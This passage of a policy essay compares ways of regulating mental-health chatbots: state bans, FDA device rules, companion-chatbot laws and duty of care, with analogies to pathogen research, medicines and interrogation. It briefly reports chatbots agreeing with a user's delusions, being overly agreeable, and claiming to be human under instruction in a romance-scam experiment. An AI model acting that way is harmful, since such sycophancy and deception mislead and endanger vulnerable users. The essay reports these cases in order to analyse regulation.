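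The main objection to the law is that it restricts supervised chatbots more tightly than unsupervised ones. A psychologist who gives a patient a well-tested chatbot breaks the law even if she reads every conversation, but probably no one breaks it if the patient goes home and tells ChatGPT the same things unsupervised. Companies also have no way to earn an exception, however good their trial results. Because of the ban, someone who can't find a therapist may end up using a chatbot that no clinician has tested.

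Illinois presented the law as protecting both patients and the jobs of behavioural health providers, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Bans AI Therapy, Preserves Human Oversight in Care* (2025). A legislature may reasonably care about jobs, but protecting them does not help patients on a waiting list.

A ban on false claims seems easy to justify, because an honest user loses nothing when a chatbot stops calling itself a psychologist. The ban on supervised use is much harder to defend now that trials have found evidence of benefit. In the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care*, the psychiatrist Daniel Barron argues that regulators should judge each AI tool by the task it performs. The Illinois law distinguishes billing from therapy, but it treats a therapy homework reminder that includes a kind word the same as a full course of treatment.

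No penalty under the Illinois law appears to be public, and nobody seems to have measured whether it has helped or harmed patients. Other states can act without such a ban. Pennsylvania, which is on neither Moen's list nor Ruder's, sued Character.AI in May 2026 over characters that claimed to have medical licences.

### How a claim turns software into a medical device

Under US law, software is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease. The FDA judges that intention largely by what the maker says about the product. Suppose two companies sell the same chatbot, one as a way to manage everyday stress and the other as a treatment for anxiety disorders. Only the second company is clearly selling a medical device, and it would normally need the FDA's authorisation first.

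The FDA's guidance on "general wellness" products, revised in January 2026, covers claims about stress management and mental acuity but excludes a claim to help treat an anxiety disorder, according to *Is AI therapy FDA-approved?* (Moen, 2026). This distinction works less well for a chatbot than for a meditation timer, which does much the same thing whoever uses it. A user with severe depression can turn a chatbot conversation about stress into something close to therapy with a single message.

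The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, discussed generative AI for mental health on 6 November 2025. Michelle Tarver, who runs the FDA's device centre, told the panel that none of the more than 1,200 AI devices the agency had authorised used generative AI for a mental health condition. According to MedTech Dive, William Agnew, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, cited a study in which nearly a quarter of people who used language models had used one for mental health. The FDA had not authorised any of these products for that purpose.

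The list has since grown to 1,614 authorisations, and when Moen checked it on 29 September 2026, it still included no generative product for mental health. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not authorised a generative AI device for any condition. None seems to have been announced since. The agency has cleared some prescription apps for psychiatric conditions, including Motivista in July 2026 for certain symptoms of schizophrenia, but they are not conversational AI.

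### Examining a chatbot like a clinician

On 18 August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices. The paper covers all of medicine and includes 26 questions, according to *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026).

The paper first proposes to rank risk by how much the software does, from giving information to acting by itself, and by how bad the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. A chatbot that explains what a panic attack is would rank low on both, while one that told patients to stop taking their medication would rank high. Software for patients may need stricter controls than software for clinicians, because patients are less able to recognise a mistake, as Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains.

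The FDA's more original suggestion is a "competency-based assessment" for generative AI, with standard tests and clinical checks before a product goes on sale and monitoring afterwards. Nobody can test a product on every possible conversation in advance. Medical authorities can't test a doctor on every possible patient either, so they rely on exams, supervised practice and public reporting. According to Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026), the FDA's tests would compare products with average clinicians.

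This would probably suit therapy chatbots better than checking a fixed list of outputs, but the exam's design would matter a great deal. In the studies discussed earlier, GPT-4o diagnosed difficult cases well when it received accurate answers to its questions, yet members of the public who used it for medical advice did no better than people without it. A fair exam would need long conversations with patients who hide things, and perhaps some who ask the chatbot to agree with a delusion.

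The comparison with doctors also has a weakness. A psychiatrist is still the same person a few days after passing an exam, but a chatbot's supplier may have replaced the underlying model by then. OpenAI's August 2026 model, for example, did worse on difficult self-harm conversations than the one it replaced. The FDA has asked how device makers could detect and respond to such changes, for example through contracts with their suppliers, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). A contract requiring notice of every update might have prevented the dispute over who knew about Tessa's new software.

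The FDA also asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. That could bring a useful chatbot to patients sooner, and rare harms may only show up once many people use it. But the first users would bear more of the risk, and monitoring helps them only if someone reads the results quickly enough to act.

None of this is policy yet. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that it is not even draft guidance and does not address whether the agency would need new legal powers. It also doesn't explain when generative software counts as a device, as Covington points out. That is the most important question for wellness chatbots. Formal guidance could take years, since the FDA published a first paper on AI devices in 2019 and didn't issue the key guidance until some years after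 2021.

### What the comments disputed

The FDA asked companies, clinicians and the public for comments by 19 October. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that it received more than 500, which offered a wide variety of advice.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports ranking risk along two dimensions but warns that a badly calibrated ranking could delay useful products and discourage investment. The Chamber also wants the FDA not to regulate software that does not meet the legal definition of a device. Its position on wellness chatbots conflicts with that of Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a non-profit for young adults with chronic illnesses. He told MedTech Dive that he would like more oversight of companions and chatbots whether or not companies market them for health.

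*Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that healthcare provider groups want technology companies to be responsible for safety and performance, because the companies are best placed to evaluate their own tools. Illinois instead makes the therapist fully responsible for an AI's output. Each party should probably be responsible for what it can control. A therapist can decide which patients should use a chatbot and check how they are doing, but she can't test a model's behaviour over 50,000 conversations, as Transluce did.

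Some lawyers question whether the FDA has authority over software that does a doctor's job, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*. The FDA regulates medical products, while the states license the people who practise medicine. A chatbot that must pass a clinician's exam somewhat resembles both a medical product and a practitioner, so a company could satisfy the FDA and still break a state's licensing law.

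### A pilot that lets AI treat patients

The FDA already allows a few companies to offer unauthorised products to patients. Its TEMPO pilot, announced in December 2025, covers several chronic conditions, including depression and anxiety. The FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the agency may choose not to enforce its requirement for prior authorisation while a company collects data on how patients fare. The product must accompany treatment supervised by a clinician and must not pose a potential for serious risk. The FDA expects the company to apply for authorisation later. According to Manatt's *Access Unlocked Part 2*, the agency plans to accept about ten makers for each of four groups of conditions, and patients must give enhanced consent.

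Limbic, one of the first four participants, offers cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone through its service Unpacked. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy*, an AI voice holds 20-minute sessions with Medicare patients who have clinically significant depression or anxiety. (Medicare is the public health insurance that mainly covers older Americans.) Clinicians review the sessions, receive real-time safety alerts and can take over. Patients need only a phone, so the service can reach people without a smartphone or reliable internet.

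Another participant, SonderMind, is making an app to use alongside therapy or medication. It is not for people with suicidal thoughts, mania, psychosis or post-traumatic stress disorder, according to MedTech Dive. Such limits protect the people at greatest risk, but good results from the pilot would provide little evidence of how the app would work for them.

The pilot should provide evidence from ordinary care, which the Therabot trial could not. However, the FDA doesn't require a control group in its description of the pilot, so it may be hard to tell how much of any improvement would have happened anyway.

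Unpacked also shows how far the FDA and Illinois disagree. A psychologist in Illinois could not let an AI hold these sessions, even with a clinician watching. Illinois's law presumably still applies even though the FDA has decided not to enforce its own rules.

### Rules on how a chatbot behaves

A third approach regulates how a product interacts with users, whether or not it is therapy. Moen counts twelve laws on companion chatbots in eleven states, led by New York and California. These laws require chatbots to disclose that they are AI and to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services.

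California's law, Senate Bill 243, took effect in January 2026. As enacted, it covers AI systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, with exceptions such as customer service bots. Because this definition depends on what a chatbot can do, a company can't avoid the law just by advertising its chatbot differently. Companies must disclose that a chatbot is AI if a reasonable person might think it was human. They must also publish their procedure for responding to users' suicidal thoughts and, from July 2027, report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. If a company knows that a user is a minor, its chatbot must also suggest a break at least every three hours. People injured by a violation can sue.

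Requiring crisis referrals is sensible because independent tests in 2026 found that leading chatbots often left them out. But a company can have a procedure that works badly, and an annual count of referrals leaves out users who should have received one but didn't. The notice seems less useful, because most users of companion apps already know they are talking to software and become attached to it anyway.

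A duty of care would go further, because companies would have to take reasonable precautions even against harms that no legislature has listed. In *It's Time for Accountability* (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation urges Congress to impose such a duty to protect minors and to make companies test their chatbots and publish the results. The group mainly argues that companies can quietly drop voluntary safeguards that become inconvenient. No federal law requires chatbot companies to test for harm to children. The plaintiffs suing OpenAI already rely on a general duty of care, but a statute could establish in advance that chatbot companies owe one.

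The drawback is that the standard is vague, so a small company may not know what counts as reasonable until a court decides, years after someone has been hurt. A duty to test also works only if the company chooses the right test. The group argues that such a law would probably have made OpenAI catch the missing crisis referrals in ChatGPT for Teens. Perhaps it would, but OpenAI had already run its own tests on self-harm conversations with teenagers without checking for missing referrals.

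The UK regulates how companies manage risk during development. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, mental health tools there must meet a clinical safety standard called DCB0129. The maker must keep a record of possible hazards, explain how it has reduced each one, and have a qualified clinician approve the case for safety. It must repeat this work when it significantly changes the software, which might have caught Tessa's new feature. But the standard applies to software for health and care services in England, so it may not cover an app that people download themselves. Because the UK also defines medical devices largely by their intended purpose, it has much the same gap as the United States.

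### One wellness chatbot under each approach

The maker of Duskwell, an invented chatbot, advertises it as "a calm voice for stressful days". Duskwell remembers earlier conversations and has 300,000 users, 10,000 of them in Illinois. It never claims to offer therapy. But the company's survey finds that a third of users talk to it about depression or panic attacks, and many call it their therapist.

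| Approach | Would it cover Duskwell? | What it would require |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois ban | Probably not | Nothing, unless the state decides that Duskwell provides therapy, which would force it to withdraw |
| FDA authorisation | Not while it claims only to help with stress | Nothing now, but evidence of safety and effectiveness if it claims to treat depression |
| California's companion law | Very likely | An AI notice where users might be misled, a published crisis procedure and annual reports |
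| Duty of care, if a legislature adopts one that includes adults | Yes | Reasonable precautions for users with depression and panic attacks |
| UK safety standard | Only if health services use it | A hazard record and a safety case approved by a clinician |

The company could not be certain how Illinois would treat Duskwell. The Act doesn't specify whether each user counts as a separate violation, so if the department decided that the app was therapy, the maximum penalty could be $10,000 for a single violation or $100 million for all its Illinois users. A cautious company might block users in Illinois or remove every mention of mental health from its website, but neither step would improve the chatbot's ability to recognise a panic attack.

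The FDA's approach has a similar effect. The company would need authorisation if it ran a good trial and advertised that Duskwell reduces depression, but not if it ran no trial and kept talking about stress. Alison Darcy, who founded the therapy chatbot Woebot, writes in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences collection that her company had a safety committee chaired by an outside physician and staff to investigate each possible harm. Woebot reached more than 1.5 million people, and the company detected no serious adverse events. Darcy warns that when such work is too slow and expensive, companies may be tempted to behave as if nobody regulated them.

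California's law would protect Duskwell's users at little cost, mainly in a crisis. It would do much less for a man with obsessive-compulsive disorder who asks the chatbot for reassurance 40 times a day, since he isn't suicidal and knows the chatbot is software. A duty of care could cover him, because the company should have known from its survey that it had users with mental illness. The company might have to test how Duskwell handles repeated requests for reassurance and change its replies if they made the habit worse.

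The most promising way to close the gap would be to base a company's obligations partly on how people use its product. Once a third of Duskwell's users discuss depression or panic attacks with it, regulators could require the company to test it in long conversations with such users and publish the results, however it advertises the product. Duskwell would need full authorisation as a medical device only if the company claimed it treated an illness. But a company could avoid the testing by no longer asking users why they came, so regulators would need their own figures, perhaps from an anonymous survey of a few thousand users of each large chatbot.

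## Comparisons with pathogen research, medicines and psychology

Regulators and researchers have borrowed many of their ideas about chatbots from other fields. The FDA's proposed competency test copies the exams that doctors take, and Kaveladze and colleagues trace crisis safeguards to the ethics of research on dangerous pathogens. Such comparisons can be useful, but they can also bring in assumptions that don't fit. Four questions help to test them:

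- Who causes the harm?
- Can anyone separate the harmful use from the good one?
- Can anyone restrict access?
- What does it cost to withhold the technology?

Medicines are the closest comparison, because they can also harm people without anyone intending it. The rules for pathogen research suit the decision to publish a model's weights, but few other decisions about chatbots. The conduct of psychologists in US interrogations after 2001 shows how far a conscience and a licence can restrain a professional, which matters because a chatbot has neither.

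### How scientists review dangerous experiments

Miller and Selgelid start from seven categories of "experiments of concern" that the US National Research Council listed in 2004, such as making a vaccine ineffective or helping a pathogen spread more easily. They suggest four more, including any experiment with smallpox. A researcher whose proposal falls into one of these categories would submit it to a biosafety committee at their university, which could forbid the work.

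Some dangers appear only in the results, as with the mousepox virus, so research needs a second check before publication. In 2003, a group of journal editors and authors declared that an editor may require changes to a paper, or reject it, if publication would do more harm than good. Miller and Selgelid would apply stricter rules to a finding that someone could use directly in a weapon than to one that needs much further research. A journal might publish a directly usable finding without the details needed to repeat the experiment, and let scientists with security clearance check the work.

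They also compare five systems for deciding who has the final say. They reject leaving everything to individual scientists, who want to publish and cannot see classified information about terrorists. They also reject full government control, because governments tend to put security ahead of free inquiry. University committees without licensing seem too weak to them. Of the two remaining systems, one adds licensed laboratories, compulsory training and checks on staff, and the other gives the final say to an independent authority of scientists, security experts and ethicists.

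In July 2026, the United States tightened its rules with the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (ASPR, 2026). The government will no longer fund the most dangerous experiments, and researchers, institutions and funding agencies must each attest that a project is not one of them. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) explains that earlier rules relied on a limited list of pathogens, whereas the new policy applies to research according to its possible consequences. This resembles the idea of regulating a chatbot by how people use it instead of what its maker calls it.

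### What carries over to a chatbot with a billion users

Pathogen rules mainly guard against an outsider who turns useful knowledge into a weapon. A romance scammer fits that description well, but when a chatbot agrees with a frightened man's delusion, nobody has a harmful plan for a committee to anticipate. Even in biology, such plans are hard to foresee. *Prevention of the Development or Use of Biological Weapons* points out that scientists would need extraordinary insight into malicious people's minds to know how they might use a finding. Imperiale and Casadevall (2015), in *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern*, add that the dual-use label has failed to clearly identify which research needs extra scrutiny.

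Access is also different, since more than a billion people already use ChatGPT every week. Ian Ramshaw thinks it is too late to censor biology because so much dangerous information is already public. Miller and Selgelid reply that future publications could be more dangerous than past ones, and that scattered information does less harm than a book that collects it and explains its use in weapons. Their first point also applies to chatbots. A future model could be much more persuasive than current ones, so testing it before release still makes sense.

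Review before release matters most when a company publishes a model's weights, because it cannot recall the copies, just as a journal cannot recall what people have read. A company that runs the model on its own computers can still change or withdraw it after release. For example, OpenAI began withdrawing its overly agreeable GPT-4o update four days after starting to release it.

The scale of each harm also affects which safeguards work. Suppose a scientific paper has a 1 in 100,000 chance of helping someone start an epidemic that kills 10 million people. The expected toll is 100 deaths, but the most likely toll by far is zero, so scientists can't wait for harm to appear and then improve their rules. Now suppose a chatbot seriously harms 1 in 100,000 of its billion users each year, or 10,000 people. A company that looked for them could find some, learn what went wrong and change the product.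 Monitoring is therefore much more useful for chatbots than for pathogen research, though it comes too late for the first people harmed.

In pathogen research, several people can stop a dangerous project. *The dual use of research ethics committees* lists scientists, their institutions, professional societies and publishers among those who influence what goes ahead. An AI company often designs, tests and releases a model itself, so one group of managers can make all these decisions. The company also holds the conversations and internal test results that outside reviewers would need. Biologists, by contrast, lack the most relevant security information because governments keep it from them.

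Withholding a discovery in biology may delay a vaccine or a treatment, but withholding a chatbot's emotional support affects people immediately, including some who have nobody else to talk to. Miller and Selgelid recommend looking for a new option that avoids such a trade-off, an approach they call "designing-in ethics". For example, a companion app that says goodbye when the user does removes the pressure to stay while still offering comfort.

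### Medicines: dose, prescription and off-label use

In *Unequal Benefits, Unequal Harms*, a discussion paper from the UK's Centre for Mental Health, Gilbert describes his experience as a patient with both medicines and chatbots. When he cut his dose of an anti-anxiety medicine by a quarter, he suffered badly for several days and asked ChatGPT whether this could be withdrawal. It said it could, and helped him plan his next reduction. Over the following weeks he turned to it more and more for reassurance, and it reinforced his belief that his eye movements caused his anxiety. His therapist told him to stop using it. He later went back to it, mostly for feedback on his day, and still uses it more during setbacks.

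ChatGPT seems to have helped Gilbert at first and harmed him as he used it more. Many medicines also become harmful as the dose rises, but a pharmacist can measure a dose of medicine, and nobody knows how much conversation with a chatbot is safe. In the MIT trial, people who used ChatGPT for longer ended up lonelier, but they chose how long to use it, so the extra use may not have caused the loneliness. The content matters as well as the amount. An hour spent preparing someone for a difficult phone call may do more good than ten minutes spent reassuring someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder.

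Prescriptions help to separate good uses of a medicine from harmful ones. Before prescribing a drug, a doctor asks about pregnancy, kidney disease and other medicines, because a drug that helps one patient may endanger another. Tessa's diet advice raised the same problem, and a chatbot could ask similar questions. Requiring a prescription for every emotional conversation would be impractical, though, and would exclude people who can't get an appointment. The requirement makes more sense for a product like Therabot, which targets an illness.

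Doctors in the United States may also prescribe an approved medicine for a purpose that the FDA has not approved, which is called off-label use. Kaiser Permanente's *FDA Advisories for Antidepressants* notes that this is common with antidepressants for children and teenagers, since the FDA has approved only some of them for this age group. Someone who uses a general-purpose chatbot as a therapist is doing something similar, but without a doctor to judge whether it is suitable. Gilbert reports that if a developer finds that its general-purpose model gives health advice, Australia's medicines regulator requires it to prevent this or stop supplying the model and seek approval. This closes the intended-use loophole, but it could also block good advice like the advice Gilbert received about withdrawal.

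Gilbert argues that the usual sequence of testing a product and then monitoring it assumes the product stays the same, whereas chatbots change all the time. He also thinks chatbot companies may copy drug companies that get around doctors by advertising directly to patients. The comparisons with dose and off-label use go beyond his argument.

### Watching a product after it goes on sale

A trial with a few hundred patients can miss a harm that affects one person in 10,000, so regulators keep monitoring medicines after approval. The UK's Yellow Card scheme, which collects reports of suspected side effects from patients and doctors, can reveal an unexpected problem but not how often it occurs or what causes it.

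Larger studies can answer some of those questions. In January 2026, the FDA asked manufacturers to remove a warning about suicidal thoughts from popular weight-loss drugs, according to Bloomberg Law's *FDA Wants Suicide Warning Removed From Weight-Loss Drugs* (2026). NEI's *This Month in Psychopharmacology* describes part of the evidence, a study of more than 2.2 million patients who had started either a drug of this type or a different diabetes drug. Patients who started a drug of this type had no higher risk of intentional self-harm than the others. This comparison is fairer than one with the general population, which differs from these patients in many other ways.

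A similar study of chatbots could compare people who use two different models. But companies hold the conversations and health services hold the medical records, so researchers would need users' consent to link them. Voluntary reports may not be an adequate substitute. Gilbert writes that UK officials have received fewer complaints about AI products than they expected, even though officials abroad are seeing an increase. This could mean that the products are safe, or that people don't know where to complain.

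### Did the antidepressant warning do harm?

The US warning on antidepressants for young people shows that a warning may do harm even though it leaves the product available.

In October 2004, the FDA decided to require a boxed warning, its strongest kind, about suicidal thoughts and behaviour in people under 18 who take antidepressants. *What Do Patient-Level Studies Tell Us About Antidepressants and Suicide Risk?* (Pies, 2026) summarises the evidence, which came from 24 short trials with more than 4,400 young patients. About 4 percent of those on antidepressants had suicidal thoughts or behaviour, compared with 2 percent on a placebo. *Antidepressant Prescribing and Suicide/Self-Harm by Young Australians* gives the ratio between these risks as 1.95, with a confidence interval from 1.28 to 2.98, so chance is an unlikely explanation. No patients in these trials died by suicide.

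The FDA extended its suicide warning for antidepressants to people under 25 in 2007. Scientific American's *Risks and Benefits Collide in Expanded Suicide Warning for Antidepressants* reports that the agency also took the unusual step of adding that depression itself increases the risk of suicide.

The FDA wanted its warnings about pediatric antidepressants to make doctors watch young patients more closely. Soumerai, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Intended and unintended outcomes after FDA pediatric antidepressant warnings*, found 34 studies of the warnings' effects, of which 11 met their standards for avoiding bias. Only one had measured whether doctors monitored patients more, and it found no evidence that they did. Several found less mental health care after the warnings, followed by marked increases in suicide deaths and in poisonings with psychiatric drugs, which the researchers treat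 as a sign of suicide attempts. The Hospitalist reports that visits to doctors for depression fell by 20 to 40 percent and antidepressant use by 20 to 50 percent.

Soumerai told Psychiatric News that the warnings had caused fear and stigma among young people, parents and clinicians. One of his team's studies, described in the article, compared suicide deaths at ages 10 to 24 from 1990 to 2002 with those from 2005 to 2017. Such a comparison can show that a trend changed, but many other things also changed in those years, including the economy and how teenagers used the internet.

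*Duty to Warn* (Spielmans, Spence-Sing and Parry, 2020) defends the warning and disputes the claim that it led to more suicides. Some studies behind that claim compare total prescriptions with total suicides, so they cannot show whether the young people who died had gone without treatment. The Australian paper makes a similar criticism of a well-known study that linked a 22 percent fall in prescriptions to suicides. In a commentary on *Duty to Warn*, Goodman and Storch (2020) praise the defence but note that its conclusions also rest mostly on correlations. Goodman has an interest in the question because he chaired the FDA committee whose hearings led to the warning.

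The warning also gave doctors and parents important information, without which they would have had a misleadingly favourable picture of the drugs. Hengartner (2020), in *Antidepressant Prescriptions in Children and Adolescents*, writes that drug companies sponsored most of the trials in young people, that many unfavourable results went unpublished, and that published papers misrepresented how often patients became suicidal.

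The original risk estimate also has weaknesses. Pies points out that it counts a passing suicidal thought and a suicide attempt as the same kind of event, although most people who have such thoughts never attempt suicide. Most company trials also exclude people who are already actively suicidal, so they provide little evidence about the patients doctors worry about most. Pies concludes that antidepressants seem protective overall in adults and do not increase suicide deaths in young people.

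The fall in treatment seems fairly well established, but it is much less certain that the warning caused deaths. The fall matters even if the warning caused no deaths. Suppose a warning puts 200 depressed teenagers off taking an antidepressant. If the trial results apply, avoiding the drug spares about four of them from suicidal thoughts or behaviour, while all 200 lose whatever benefit it would have brought. Whether the warning does more good than harm depends on how well the drug works and what the teenagers do instead. If they all got good therapy, the warning would probably help them, but the studies that Soumerai and colleagues reviewed suggest that many got less care of any kind.

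The same reasoning applies to chatbots, though none of these researchers was writing about them. A notice that a chatbot may worsen suicidal thoughts could lead one user to call a friend and another to talk to nobody. The antidepressant warning reached doctors, who could have monitored their patients more closely, though they mostly didn't. A notice on a chatbot usually reaches only the user, who may be too ill to act on it.

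The UK's medicines regulator, the MHRA, has found a better form of warning. Its *Antidepressants* (2026) announces a new boxed warning in the leaflet that comes with antidepressants, and a card for patients. The regulator asks doctors to discuss the risk with patients, tell them where to get urgent help and advise them to talk to a professional before stopping the medicine. A chatbot's warning could likewise name someone to contact, and before showing it to everyone, a company could test whether users contact that person.

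### Psychologists and interrogation after 2001

Writers often compare chatbots with therapists. The history of interrogation extends the comparison to professionals who used psychological knowledge to hurt people.

In the 1960s, the psychologist Martin Seligman and his colleagues found that dogs exposed to electric shocks they could not escape later stopped trying, even when escape was easy. This "learned helplessness" became an influential explanation of depression. After the 11 September 2001 attacks, the CIA hired two psychologists, James Mitchell and Bruce Jessen, who drew on the same idea to design brutal interrogations. They had helped train American troops to withstand capture. According to the US Senate Intelligence Committee's 2014 report, neither had any experience as an interrogator, and the CIA paid their company $81 million. The committee concluded that the methods did not work,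 which the CIA disputes. Seligman has said he was horrified that anyone used his research in this way.

Other psychologists advised military interrogators at Guantánamo Bay. In the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2005, Bloche and Marks reported that interrogators there had been able to use detainees' medical information to plan interrogations. A prisoner who told a doctor about a phobia could have revealed a weakness to his interrogators. If someone tells a companion app that he is afraid of being alone, the company could similarly use that fear to keep him online.

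The profession was slow to respond. In 2005, a task force of the American Psychological Association decided that psychologists could ethically advise interrogators, arguing that their presence would help keep interrogations safe. In 2006, the American Medical Association and the American Psychiatric Association told their members not to take part directly in interrogations. In 2010, the psychologists' association changed its ethics code to say that laws or orders could not justify violating human rights. In 2015, an investigation by the lawyer David Hoffman found that some of the association's officials had worked with the Defense Department to keep the ethical rules loose, though some of the people he criticised dispute this. The association's council then voted almost unanimously to ban psychologists from national security interrogations.

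Individual objections sometimes worked faster. In late 2002, Michael Gelles, the chief psychologist of the Navy's criminal investigation service, learned of abusive methods at Guantánamo and objected. The Navy's top lawyer took up the complaint, and in January 2003 Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld withdrew his approval of the harshest methods, although he approved a new list that April. Licensing achieved less; the Texas board dismissed a complaint against Mitchell in 2011.

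### What could replace a conscience and a licence

A company can train a chatbot to refuse harmful requests, but these refusals are easier to remove than a person's conscience. The company can remove them by retraining the model, and anyone with a downloadable copy can try to do the same. In the romance scam experiment, three leading models claimed to be human every time because their instructions required it. Unlike Gelles, a chatbot can't complain to someone outside the organisation unless its maker has given it a way to do so.

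An AI company's employees can object on grounds of conscience. British Columbia alleges that OpenAI's reviewers wanted to warn the police about the Tumbler Ridge attacker and that their superiors refused. If this is true, the reviewers' position was rather like that of Gelles, but no outside authority had a duty to hear them. Legal protection for employees who tell a regulator about a serious danger would probably be the closest substitute for a professional's conscience.

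It is harder to find an AI equivalent of a psychologist's licence. Revoking a licence affects perhaps a few dozen patients, but withdrawing ChatGPT would affect a billion users, many of whom it helps. Regulators would be reluctant to do that, and companies would know it. The power to suspend a single feature, such as unprompted messages to lonely users, would be a more credible threat.

The 2015 ban suggests another substitute. The association could not remove learned helplessness from textbooks, and therapists still needed to understand it, so it prohibited a role instead. Similarly, a rule could forbid using signs of distress for advertising, for pricing or to keep people online. This would be easier to enforce than a ban on persuasive language, because investigators could look for sales targets and engagement goals in the company's records.

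The table gives short answers to the four questions for each field, and its last row shows which comparisons published writers have already drawn.

| Question | Pathogen research | Medicines | Psychology | Chatbots used for support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who causes the harm? | Mostly outsiders who misuse results | Often nobody on purpose | Professionals and their employers | Users, outsiders, the company or nobody on purpose |
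| Can anyone separate harmful use from good? | Partly, by type of experiment | Often, by patient and dose | Often, by role and consent | Sometimes, with enough context |
| Can anyone restrict access? | Yes, until publication | Yes, through prescriptions | Only to the profession, not the knowledge | Yes for hosted models, no for downloaded copies |
| What does withholding cost? | Slower progress on vaccines and treatments | Untreated illness | Less help for patients | Lost comfort, sometimes with no alternative |
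| Have published writers compared it with chatbots? | Yes | Yes, for testing, monitoring and advertising | Yes for therapists, apparently not for interrogation | |
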